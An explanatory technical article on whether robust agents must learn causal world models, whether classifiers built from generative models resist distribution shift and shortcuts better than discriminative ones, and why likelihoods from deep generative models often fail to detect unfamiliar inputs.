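The causal model is a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A local intervention applies a fixed rule to one variable, such as setting it to "frost" or reversing its value. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with given probabilities. An agent is anything that makes a decision, including a classifier. Its regret is the best average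 utility any policy could obtain minus the average utility the agent obtains.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all environments its policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility. The model is exact when regret is zero. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

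The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. Choosing a label usually satisfies this, but steering a robot does not.
- No single policy is best under every distribution.
- The agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe, and receives a description of each intervention.
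- The variables include all common causes, and each has a finite number of values.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the list of variables and the agent's utility function.

"Almost all" excludes exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the outcomes but never their average.

The proof extracts the model by watching where the agent's decisions switch. Suppose that an agent has to decide in advance whether to order replacement tomato plants. Compared with not ordering, an order gains 1 if the old plants die and loses 1 if they survive. An observer who knows this, but knows nothing about frost, can proceed as follows:

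1. The observer tells the agent that frost will reach the garden with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will make sure the plants survive. Frost kills the plants 60% of the time, so the average gain from ordering is q(0.60 − 0.40) − (1 − q).
2. This is zero at q = 0.833. An optimal agent orders above that value and doesn't order below it.
3. The observer sees only the switch at 0.833. Writing p for the unknown chance that frost kills the plants, the observer solves q(2p − 1) = 1 − q and gets p = 0.60.
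4. The observer repeats the procedure with frost prevented, this time mixed with certain death of the plants. The switch comes at 0.526, which gives p = 0.05. The two probabilities differ, so frost must affect the plants.
5. The observer then leaves the weather alone and mixes it with certain death. The switch comes at 0.559, so the overall chance of loss is 0.105. Since 0.105 = 0.60f + 0.05(1 − f), frost has a probability f of 0.10.

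We can therefore infer how common frost is and what it does from the agent's decisions about whether to order plants. The general proof works backwards from the utility in the same way, one cause at a time. An agent with some regret may switch decisions slightly too early or too late, which causes errors in what we infer.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. To handle both changed label frequencies and changed inputs correctly, a system would have to learn whether x causes y or y causes x. Richens and Everitt point out that p(x, y) does not determine this without further assumptions. More data of the same kind would not help, but data from several different conditions might.

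*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and changes the products in it.

### New goals in the same environment

A related theorem concerns agents that receive new goals while the environment stays the same. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned to predict its environment. The paper is now titled *General agents contain world models*.

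The world model in this theorem is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. The agent can see the state fully, there are finitely many states, each is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a chain of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such chains. On every goal, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then estimate each P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

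√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.073 for chains of 101 subgoals and 0.0073 for chains of 10,001.

This proof also uses forced choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.6. The observer gives a robot the goal of pulling the lever 100 times and having the door open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A capable robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches near k = 60, and the observer can infer the probability from that.

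The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal for every next-step goal and behaves identically whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

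Achieving new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new conditions. An agent that knows how each action changes the state can plan perfectly, even if it doesn't know which of two features causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction once an outside intervention changes one of the features. Skill at many tasks in one environment is therefore weaker evidence of a causal model than steady performance across many environments.

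Two papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi also proves that knowing exactly what each action leads to is not, in general, enough to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

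### What the theorems leave open

The theorems of Richens and colleagues start from an agent's behaviour, so they do not establish that the agent contains or uses an explicit model. This is the main objection in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which adds that the extracted model depends on the observer's list of variables. An observer could extract one model by asking an agent about salt intake and blood pressure, and a different model by asking the same agent about diet and life expectancy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes the same gap between behaviour and internal structure, and adds that the extraction assumes an unlimited number of exact queries.

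The objection is right. A printed table of the best decision for every mixture of interventions would pass all the tests in the tomato example. An observer could extract the causal model from it, although no part of the table represents frost acting on plants. A discriminative network could also meet the theorem's conditions, so the result is not an argument for building systems as generative models. Richens and colleagues write that their 2025 theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. Nayebi comes somewhat closer to internal structure and proves that capable agents must remember certain differences between past observations, but only those that matter to the goals on which the agent is tested.

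Another objection in the LessWrong post is that the 2024 theorem's agent receives a description of each intervention, while a real agent has to detect changes through its senses. One of the theorem's authors replied that adapting without the description is strictly harder, so any agent that manages it must have learned a causal model too. The reply is correct, but if a change leaves no trace in what an agent observes, the agent has no way to choose the right policy for it, and the theorem then implies nothing about what the agent has learned.

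How training could produce a causal model is a separate problem. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives a system an incentive to learn causes but does not guarantee that it will. They also expect, but do not prove, that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts will have learned part of the causal model. Their result does imply that an ordinary classifier without an approximate causal model must do badly under at least some shifts in the full set, though those shifts may never occur in practice.

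### How much change one prediction can survive

Robustness quantification deals with a single prediction. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how far a generative classifier's distribution could change before its label for a given input flips. In the simplest version, someone replaces a share ε of the learned distribution p(x, y) with any other distribution. The smallest share that can flip the label is

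ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the difference between p(x, y) for the most probable label and for the runner-up.

In the original mailbox, 8% of all messages are spam containing "refund" and 4% are other messages containing it, so Δ is 0.04 and the label "spam" has a robustness of 0.038. Replacing just under 4% of the mail with ordinary messages that mention refunds would change the label. For a message without the word, Δ is 0.76 − 0.12 = 0.64, and the label "other" has a robustness of 0.39.

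The rise in spam from 20% to 50% is equivalent to replacing 37.5% of the old mail with more spam of the usual kind. Since 0.375 is below 0.39, the label "other" was guaranteed not to change, and it didn't. The label "spam" had no such guarantee, but it stayed the same because this change made spam more likely, whereas the measure is based on the worst possible change.

Robustness differs from confidence most on rare inputs. If an unusual message has a joint probability of 0.0001 with spam and 0.000001 with other mail, the classifier's confidence that it is spam is 99%, but the robustness is only about 0.0001. A discriminative model cannot provide this robustness measure because it does not model p(x, y).

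Detavernier and De Bock tested the idea on 14 datasets of at most 3,000 examples each, using naive Bayes and generative forests, a generative relative of decision trees. They discarded the least reliable predictions first and measured accuracy on the rest. Robustness could outperform standard measures of uncertainty, both with and without distribution shift, and combining the two could work better still. In a second paper, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026), they alter the separate probabilities inside the model, such as how often a word appears in spam, and again find that more robust predictions tend to be correct more often. These are small models of tabular data, far simpler than image or language networks. The measure ranks predictions by how much change they would withstand, but it does not estimate how much conditions have changed,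 so it cannot identify which predictions are now wrong.

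## Are classifiers built from generative models more robust?

In Ng and Jordan's classic 2001 comparison of the two kinds of classifier, naive Bayes can beat logistic regression with few training examples but not with unlimited data. Under certain assumptions, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. If a spam filter goes from tracking 30 words to 900, naive Bayes needs about twice as many examples and logistic regression about 30 times as many.

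Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested whether this trade-off holds for transformers, the networks behind current language models. They trained several kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine datasets, using from 128 examples to the full set. With 12-layer networks, the generative classifiers did better on small training sets, but this advantage disappeared as the data grew, much as Ng and Jordan's result suggests. With one-layer networks, every classifier performed close to chance on small sets, and only the discriminative one kept improving with more data. Generative classifiers seem to have an advantage only when the network is large enough to model the text.

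These results concern new inputs of the same kind as the training data, not robustness to distribution shift. That was hard to study on photographs or long texts until good generative models of them existed. The evidence now favours generative classifiers on several image benchmarks but is conflicting on text.

### How a generator can classify

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes random noise into a picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the picture almost disappears. The network receives the noisy picture and its label and predicts the noise. To classify a new picture, one uses the same network as follows:

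1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Run the network once for each label, predicting the noise each time.
3. Measure the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

The correct label should give the lowest error because it helps the network tell picture from noise. Given the label "waterbird", for instance, the network can expect a long bill and treat a faint streak as part of the bird. In symbols, if x is the picture, ε the added noise, xₜ the noisy picture and ε̂(xₜ, y) the network's prediction under label y, then

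log p(x|y) ≈ constant − average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε‖²

so the lowest error corresponds to the highest likelihood. With equal priors, that label is also the most probable one.

For text, the generative classifier is a language model trained on texts that each start with a special token for their label. To classify a new text, we compare its probability after each label, as in the earlier spam example. Suppose that after the label "harmless", the three words of "thanks for explaining" have probabilities 0.02, 0.3 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.00006. After the label "toxic", they have probabilities 0.005, 0.3 and 0.004, which multiply to 0.000006. The comment is ten times as likely under "harmless", so with equal priors, the probability that it is harmless is 0.91.

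If the label token comes after the text instead, the same network predicts the label from the words. It then classifies discriminatively, using p(y|x), even though it has also learned to predict text.

### Five benchmarks

The most thorough case for generative classifiers comes from Li and colleagues, who built them from diffusion models for four image benchmarks and from a language model for one text benchmark. They compared them with classifiers trained by the ordinary discriminative method and by three methods that try to reduce reliance on shortcuts without knowing what the shortcut is. They trained the classifiers from scratch and tuned them only on data resembling the training set, because in practice nobody knows in advance how the data will shift.

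The table gives accuracy in percent. "After the shift" means worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon, where it means accuracy on slides from the new hospital. Each discriminative figure is the best of the four methods' results in that column.

| Benchmark | Task | Shift | Discriminative, after the shift | Generative, after the shift | Discriminative, ordinary test | Generative, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
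| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Unusual backgrounds | 32.9 | 79.4 | 90.8 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Blond men, rare in training | 68.9 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Camelyon | Tumour in tissue slides | A hospital not in the training data | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 31.8 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Comments about particular groups of people | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

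The generative classifier did best after the shift on all five benchmarks, but its lead ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. It also did worse on the ordinary test for CelebA and CivilComments, where the strongest alternative was a simple method that trains on equal numbers of examples from each class. On CivilComments, that method scored 3.3 points lower on the worst group but 10.3 points higher on the ordinary test (90.1% against 79.8%). Many users would therefore prefer it.

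A classifier can do well after a shift because it is better at the task overall. Researchers therefore look for effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy after a shift than the classifier's ordinary accuracy would predict. Li and colleagues found it on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results were noisy. They also found it on two other sets of photographs, whose test pictures show different subtypes of the training classes. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were more accurate both before and after the shift, but the two accuracies followed the same trend as for the discriminative classifiers. The Waterbirds result, the most striking of the five, may therefore owe much to learning birds better from fewer than 5,000 pictures. That is closer to the advantage Ng and Jordan described than to a special resistance to shortcuts.

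### Why modelling the whole input might help

A generative classifier still uses shortcuts such as the background. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds appear on land, so a land background is 19 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird. If the bird's appearance and the background are independent given the label, a generative classifier gets a gull on land right only if the gull's appearance is more than 19 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird.

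A discriminative network may never learn much about what gulls look like, because it can fit most of the training pictures from the background alone, and its training signal then fades. A generative model has to account for the gull's pixels whatever the background, so it keeps getting a training signal from the bird itself.

Li and colleagues looked for this difference on CivilComments by measuring the gradient from each training comment. They compared the majority of comments, where the shortcut gives the right label, with a minority where it doesn't, namely toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative network, the gradient from the majority soon vanished, while the gradient from the minority started high and then decayed. In the generative network, the two groups had similar gradients, which grew slightly during training. A generative model's gradient need not reach zero, because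 the model can always make a comment slightly more probable.

A lasting gradient shows that the network is still learning something, which could be punctuation habits as easily as toxicity. The matched-architecture test is more direct. Li and colleagues trained the same language-model architecture on CivilComments in three ways:

- To predict only the label, which gave 35.7% on the worst group and 91.4% on the ordinary test.
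- To predict the words and then the label, which gave 35.4% and 91.7%.
- To predict the words after seeing the label, which gave 61.4% and 79.8%.

The worst-group score rose only when the network modelled the text separately for each label and used the resulting likelihoods to classify it. Learning to model text made no difference by itself.

Model size does not explain the image results either. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. In the main text comparison, the discriminative network was larger.

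Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, had already concluded that generative modelling alone does not prevent shortcuts. They studied hybrid models, which learn p(x) and p(y|x) together rather than p(x|y). In one experiment, they trained an ordinary classifier to predict hair colour from CelebA photographs, to which they had added a small blue square that usually indicated the class. They then trained a second network to reconstruct each photograph from the classifier's internal code. The reconstructions showed the square clearly, but the faces did not resemble the originals, so the code had kept the shortcut and lost most of the information about the person.

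Their remedy uses a network that compresses each picture into a code and reconstructs the picture from it. During training, the classifier can use only a small part of the code, and the shortcut tends to collect there because it is compact and predictive. The rest of the code has to hold most of the rest of the picture, including the hair. A new classifier trained on that remainder then has little access to the shortcut. The method assumes that the shortcut is easier to encode than the real feature, and it would discard the real feature if the opposite were true.

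### When the real feature is noisy

Li and colleagues also studied the two approaches on artificial data. The label is +1 or −1. The real feature equals the label plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples, and another 1,024 features are noise. The discriminative classifier is logistic regression. The generative one is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to the examples of each label, assuming both curves have the same spread.

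LDA and logistic regression did about equally well on ordinary test data, but LDA did much better on examples where the shortcut misleads. It gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the real feature to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both the ordinary test data and the misleading examples.

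The reversal is easiest to follow with unlimited data, where the noise features get zero weight. LDA's weight for a feature is then the difference between its averages under the two labels, divided by its variance within a label. For the real feature, the averages are +1 and −1, so the weight is 2/0.15² = 88.9. If the shortcut has the values +1 and −1, its averages are +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, which is far too small to outweigh the real feature.

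With a standard deviation of 0.6, the real feature's weight falls to 2/0.6² = 5.6, while the shortcut's weight is still 4.4. When the shortcut misleads, the average score is only about 1.1, the difference between the unrounded weights. Random variation in the real feature is often large enough to cancel this, so LDA gets 63% of these examples right. The real feature alone would get 95%.

Logistic regression gives the shortcut a weight of 2.2 and gets 84% of the misleading examples right. This weight is correct for the ordinary data, because the shortcut is right nine times in ten, which gives odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. LDA gives it a weight of 4.4, which corresponds to odds of 85 to 1, because it models a feature that has only two values with a bell curve. This wrong assumption about the inputs leads directly to wrong answers, as the double counting in naive Bayes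 does.

Li and colleagues summarise the pattern as a preference for features that agree consistently with the label. Using 32 training examples, they varied the size of the shortcut and the amount of noise, and found that neither logistic regression nor LDA was always better. With little noise, logistic regression did better both on ordinary data and after the shift. With a lot of noise, it overfitted and LDA did better on both. For some settings in between, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and LDA did better after the shift, as happened with the larger networks on CelebA and CivilComments.

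Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that LDA has an unfair advantage on this kind of data because its solution comes from a formula, while logistic regression has to find its weights step by step. They replaced both models with small neural networks of almost equal size, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, and trained both by gradient descent.

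The discriminative network then did better overall and on the worst group, regardless of the amount of training data. The generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance as the number of noise features increased. A second comparison, between two small transformers, gave similar results.

This experiment shows that a generative classifier can be more fragile than a discriminative one, but it probably exaggerates how fragile generative classifiers are. Under either label, the shortcut's values come from a mixture of two bell curves, one for examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and one for examples where it doesn't. The generative network could describe each feature only with a single bell curve, given the label and the features before it, and more data would not remove that limit. Noise features are equally likely under both labels, so they should cancel out, and the collapse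 suggests that the network had estimated them badly. A generative classifier adds up such errors over every feature it models. Larger networks with more flexible outputs should make fewer of these errors.

### Conflicting results on text

The two research groups tested the same kinds of language model on CivilComments and got opposite results. All figures below are percentages, and those from Kasa, Raavi and colleagues are for their largest models trained from scratch.

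| Position of the label | Li and colleagues, ordinary test | Li and colleagues, worst group | Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, ordinary test | Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the text | 91.7 | 35.4 | 92.1 | 54.0 |
| Before the text (generative classifier) | 79.8 | 61.4 | 90.0 | 36.7 |

The overall accuracies suggest that part of the explanation is how readily each classifier labels comments toxic. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, so a program that called every comment harmless would score 88.6% overall and 0% on its worst group. The smallest generative model of Kasa, Raavi and colleagues got the same scores. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues scored only 79.8% overall, so it must have labelled many harmless comments as toxic. A classifier that labels comments toxic more readily catches more of the toxic ones, which are often the worst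 group, but makes more mistakes on harmless ones.

Some of the 26-point gain in the matched-architecture test may therefore reflect the classifier's decision threshold rather than what it learned about toxicity. The groups also selected their models differently. Li and colleagues used an accuracy measure that weights toxic and harmless comments equally, while Kasa, Raavi and colleagues used one that mostly reflects performance on the harmless majority. A comparison at equal overall accuracy would be more informative than either set of figures.

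Kasa, Raavi and colleagues created a shortcut in a set of film reviews by having a language model rewrite them in youth slang or Shakespearean English. In the strongest version, 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. They then tested classifiers on reviews with randomly assigned styles. The worst-group accuracy of a generative classifier built on GPT-2, an early language model, fell almost to zero, while that of BERT, a discriminative text encoder, fell to about 27%. The two networks also differ in architecture and earlier training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generative approach. But it does show that modelling the whole text is not enough to prevent shortcuts.

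Random damage to a text is a different kind of change because it has no connection to the label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues deleted random words, or replaced them with other random words, and measured how much damage it took to lower each classifier's score by 10%. The discriminative classifier, a 12-layer encoder, withstood the deletion of 51% of words or the replacement of 32%, compared with 38% and 29% for the generative language model. With six layers, the encoder again withstood more damage, by about one percentage point for deletion and eight for replacement.

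A text diffusion model, which is trained to restore masked words, was the most robust model in three of the four tests. Its training in repairing damaged text may matter more than whether it counts as generative. In these tests, it also classified each text by filling in a masked label at the end, rather than by comparing the likelihood of the text under each label.

None of this contradicts the results of Li and colleagues on images, and Kasa, Gupta and colleagues note that their own findings may not extend to distribution shifts. They also cite a 2025 study by Stanley, Forkert and Wilms as further evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts. That study was an initial investigation of diffusion classifiers on synthetic brain images, which let researchers control the shortcut, but success on them is only indirect evidence about real scans.

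### Pretrained models

Training from scratch allows a clean comparison, but most engineers start from a network already trained on a large dataset. In a preliminary test on CelebA, Li and colleagues took a discriminative network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs and trained it further to recognise blond hair. The earlier training helped, but the network still lacked the effective robustness of a generative classifier trained only on CelebA.

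The results on Waterbirds are different. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% accuracy on the worst group with a network pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 32.2% for training from scratch. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird, so the pretrained network had already learned something about birds before it was trained on images with misleading backgrounds.

The generative classifier was also partly pretrained. Its diffusion model works on compressed images, and the network that compresses them had been trained on other images. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted to Waterbirds alone, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. On Camelyon, the same replacement raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%, and they conclude that the pretrained compression network gives no consistent advantage. On Waterbirds, though, it accounts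 for more than a third of the lead over the best discriminative method. Without it, the generative classifier does about as well as Sagawa and colleagues' pretrained network, although the two groups' training methods differed in other ways.

Pretraining did not help the generative approach on text. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues found that pretrained BERT scored 44.8% on the worst group of CivilComments, slightly more than a similar network trained from scratch. Pretrained GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, scored 32.8%, slightly less than its counterpart trained from scratch.

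### Shape and texture in distorted pictures

Earlier work used large image generators trained on captioned pictures, with no further training for classification. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three of them on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, while Parti builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a text. To classify an image, each generator measured how well the image fitted descriptions such as "A bad photo of a dog", and the best-fitting description became the label.

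One of the 17 sets contains pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96%. ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, scores 21%, so it usually follows the texture. Jaini and colleagues found a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, higher than any earlier model's.

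The table compares shape bias with average accuracy across the 17 sets. ViT-22B is a discriminative network with 22 billion parameters, trained on four billion images.

| Model | Type | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Generative | 99% | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generative | 93% | 0.69 |
| Parti | Generative | 92% | 0.58 |
| ViT-22B | Discriminative | 87% | 0.80 |
| CLIP, one description per label | Image–text matching | 80% | 0.55 |
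| CLIP, 80 descriptions per label | Image–text matching | 57% | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 | Discriminative | 21% | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | Discriminative | 57% | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | Discriminative | 78% | 0.43 |

Imagen was far more accurate than ResNet-50 but less accurate than ViT-22B. These results do not clearly favour either approach, because the models differ in size, training data and image resolution. Imagen is much smaller than ViT-22B and learned from less data, and the classifier used only Imagen's 64-by-64-pixel base model. However, Imagen's mistakes resembled people's more closely than any other tested model's did.

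All three generators did considerably worse than people on rotated pictures. They were also poor at drawing rotated objects on request, which is consistent with how they classify. If a generator gives very low probability to an upside-down dog under the description "dog", the correct label has no advantage over the others.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the shape bias came from the noise in diffusion training. Noise hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline, so a network that learns from noisy pictures has to rely on outlines. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with the same kind of noise added. It remained a discriminative classifier, but its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they also added noise to the test pictures, as a diffusion classifier does, its shape bias reached 78%.

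Training with noise therefore explains much of the shape bias, even without a generative model. It can't explain all of it, because Parti doesn't learn by removing noise and still had a shape bias of 92%. The control also weakens the link between shape bias and robustness. Training ResNet-50 with noise nearly tripled its shape bias but only raised its accuracy from 0.56 to 0.57. When the test pictures had noise too, accuracy fell to 0.43. For CLIP, using 80 descriptions per label instead of one lowered shape bias but raised accuracy.

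### Blood cells and the cost of an answer

The strongest recent evidence from a practical task comes from *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2025), which adapted Stable Diffusion to recognise types of blood cell under the microscope. The classifier was more accurate than the discriminative models on all four test sets from other laboratories, which used different microscopes, cameras or stains. The paper reports an accuracy of 85.4% against 73.8% under this kind of shift. The classifier also did better when trained on only 10, 20 or 50 images per cell type.

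On familiar data, the differences were small, and the discriminative models did better on one of the four datasets. The classifier was also built from a generator pretrained on a huge collection of web images, so the result does not separate the benefits of modelling p(x|y) from those of pretraining. *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, 2025) reports that diffusion classifiers, including some trained from scratch, were competitive with leading discriminative ones on chest X-rays and skin lesions.

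Deltadahl and colleagues give another argument that their model learned what cells look like and not just shortcuts. When ten blood specialists tried to tell its artificial cells from real ones, they were right 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. But a generator that reproduced a shortcut in the training images, such as one laboratory's staining colour, would also pass this test.

Realistic pictures are not necessary for accurate classification either. In the CelebA experiments of Li and colleagues, the diffusion model classified hair colour with 90% accuracy while the pictures it generated still had obvious flaws. A generative classifier only needs to give the input picture a higher likelihood under the right label than under the others, even if all the likelihoods are poor. Generated pictures can still help reveal a shortcut. As training went on, Li and colleagues' model became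 more likely to generate blond men, a sign that it was separating hair colour from sex.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation each classification takes. A discriminative network classifies a picture in one pass. Li and colleagues ran their diffusion model 100 times for each of two labels, or 200 passes, and each pass used a network about 15 times the size of ResNet-50. For the satellite images, which have 62 labels, they needed at least 6,200 passes per picture. They describe this much computation as impractical at present, although training each diffusion model took only about three days on one graphics processor. Generative text classifiers need only one pass per label.

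Deltadahl and colleagues reduced the computation by dropping a label as soon as a statistical test showed that its error was reliably higher than another label's. Their classifier needed an average of 42 rounds of noise, or 1.8 seconds, per image. That may be acceptable for a laboratory choosing among ten cell types, but the time increases with the number of labels.

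## Can a generative model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Classifiers trained only to predict labels can be confident about inputs that fit none of them. A model of p(x), the probability of the input itself, seems to offer a way to detect such inputs. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed training a generative model on the classifier's data and refusing to classify any input to which that model gives a low likelihood. A spam filter could then set aside a message that resembles neither spam nor ordinary mail.

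Image models made the idea testable on photographs, and it failed in a surprising way.

### House numbers and animals

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A normalizing flow converts a picture into a list of noise-like numbers through reversible steps, so it can compute the picture's exact probability density, which is probability per unit of volume in the space of possible pictures. They then compared new CIFAR-10 pictures with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that was not in Glow's training data.

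Likelihood is measured here in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by 3,072, the number of values in each picture, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389. Over a whole picture, that difference makes the likelihood about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers.

Glow models trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (1.833 bits) than to clothing (2.958 bits), where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers and the digits than to the kinds of images they were trained on. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Pictures of a single uniform colour received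 the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits for the CIFAR-10 model.

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers using the likelihood from a model that predicts one pixel at a time. The AUROC was 0.095, which means the likelihood picked the wrong image as unfamiliar about nine times in ten.

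Glow never generates house numbers when sampled at random, even though it assigns them a higher probability density than the pictures it does generate.

### Density and typicality

A region can have high density and still contain almost no samples. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density at a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it peaks at the origin. But ‖x‖² is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density at the origin is about e^500 times higher than at a typical sample, but almost no samples fall nearby because the region around the origin has so little volume.

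If unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9, they lie about 28.5 from the origin, where samples from the Gaussian almost never fall, yet their density is about e^95 times higher than that of the familiar data. Nalisnick and colleagues found this pattern in their images. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower in each colour channel. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that such data will get a higher likelihood whatever the model's weights are. Greying the images reduced their variance and, as this explanation implies, raised their likelihood.

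A detector should then flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues built such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). It compares the average of −log p(x) over a batch of inputs with the average over the training data. In the Gaussian example, −log p(x) at the origin is 500 below the average, while ordinary samples differ from the average by about 22, so the test easily flags the origin.

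With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's, even with 150 pictures in each batch. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR pictures peaked at nearly the same value, so the test could not tell them apart.

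A classifier also has to judge inputs one at a time, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that typicality tests had not yet worked in general for single inputs. One reason is that the test reduces each input to one number. In the Gaussian example, a point with one coordinate of 31.6 and 999 zeros is very unusual but has about the same density as a typical sample. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) examines the alternative of checking whether the noise-like numbers a flow produces look like draws from a Gaussian. That check would catch this point, as long as the flow turns familiar inputs into Gaussian noise.

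### Simple pictures and local patterns

Typicality describes where the house numbers lie, but not why the model puts them there. Part of the answer is that they are simple. The average log-likelihood of any dataset under any model splits into two parts:

average log-likelihood = −(entropy of the dataset) − (mismatch between the dataset and the model)

Entropy measures how varied and unpredictable the data are. The mismatch, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model describes the dataset perfectly. An unfamiliar dataset therefore gets a higher likelihood than a familiar one if its lower entropy outweighs its greater mismatch. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from a decomposition of this kind and reports that an entropy-based correction put the likelihoods in the right order on ten pairs of datasets.

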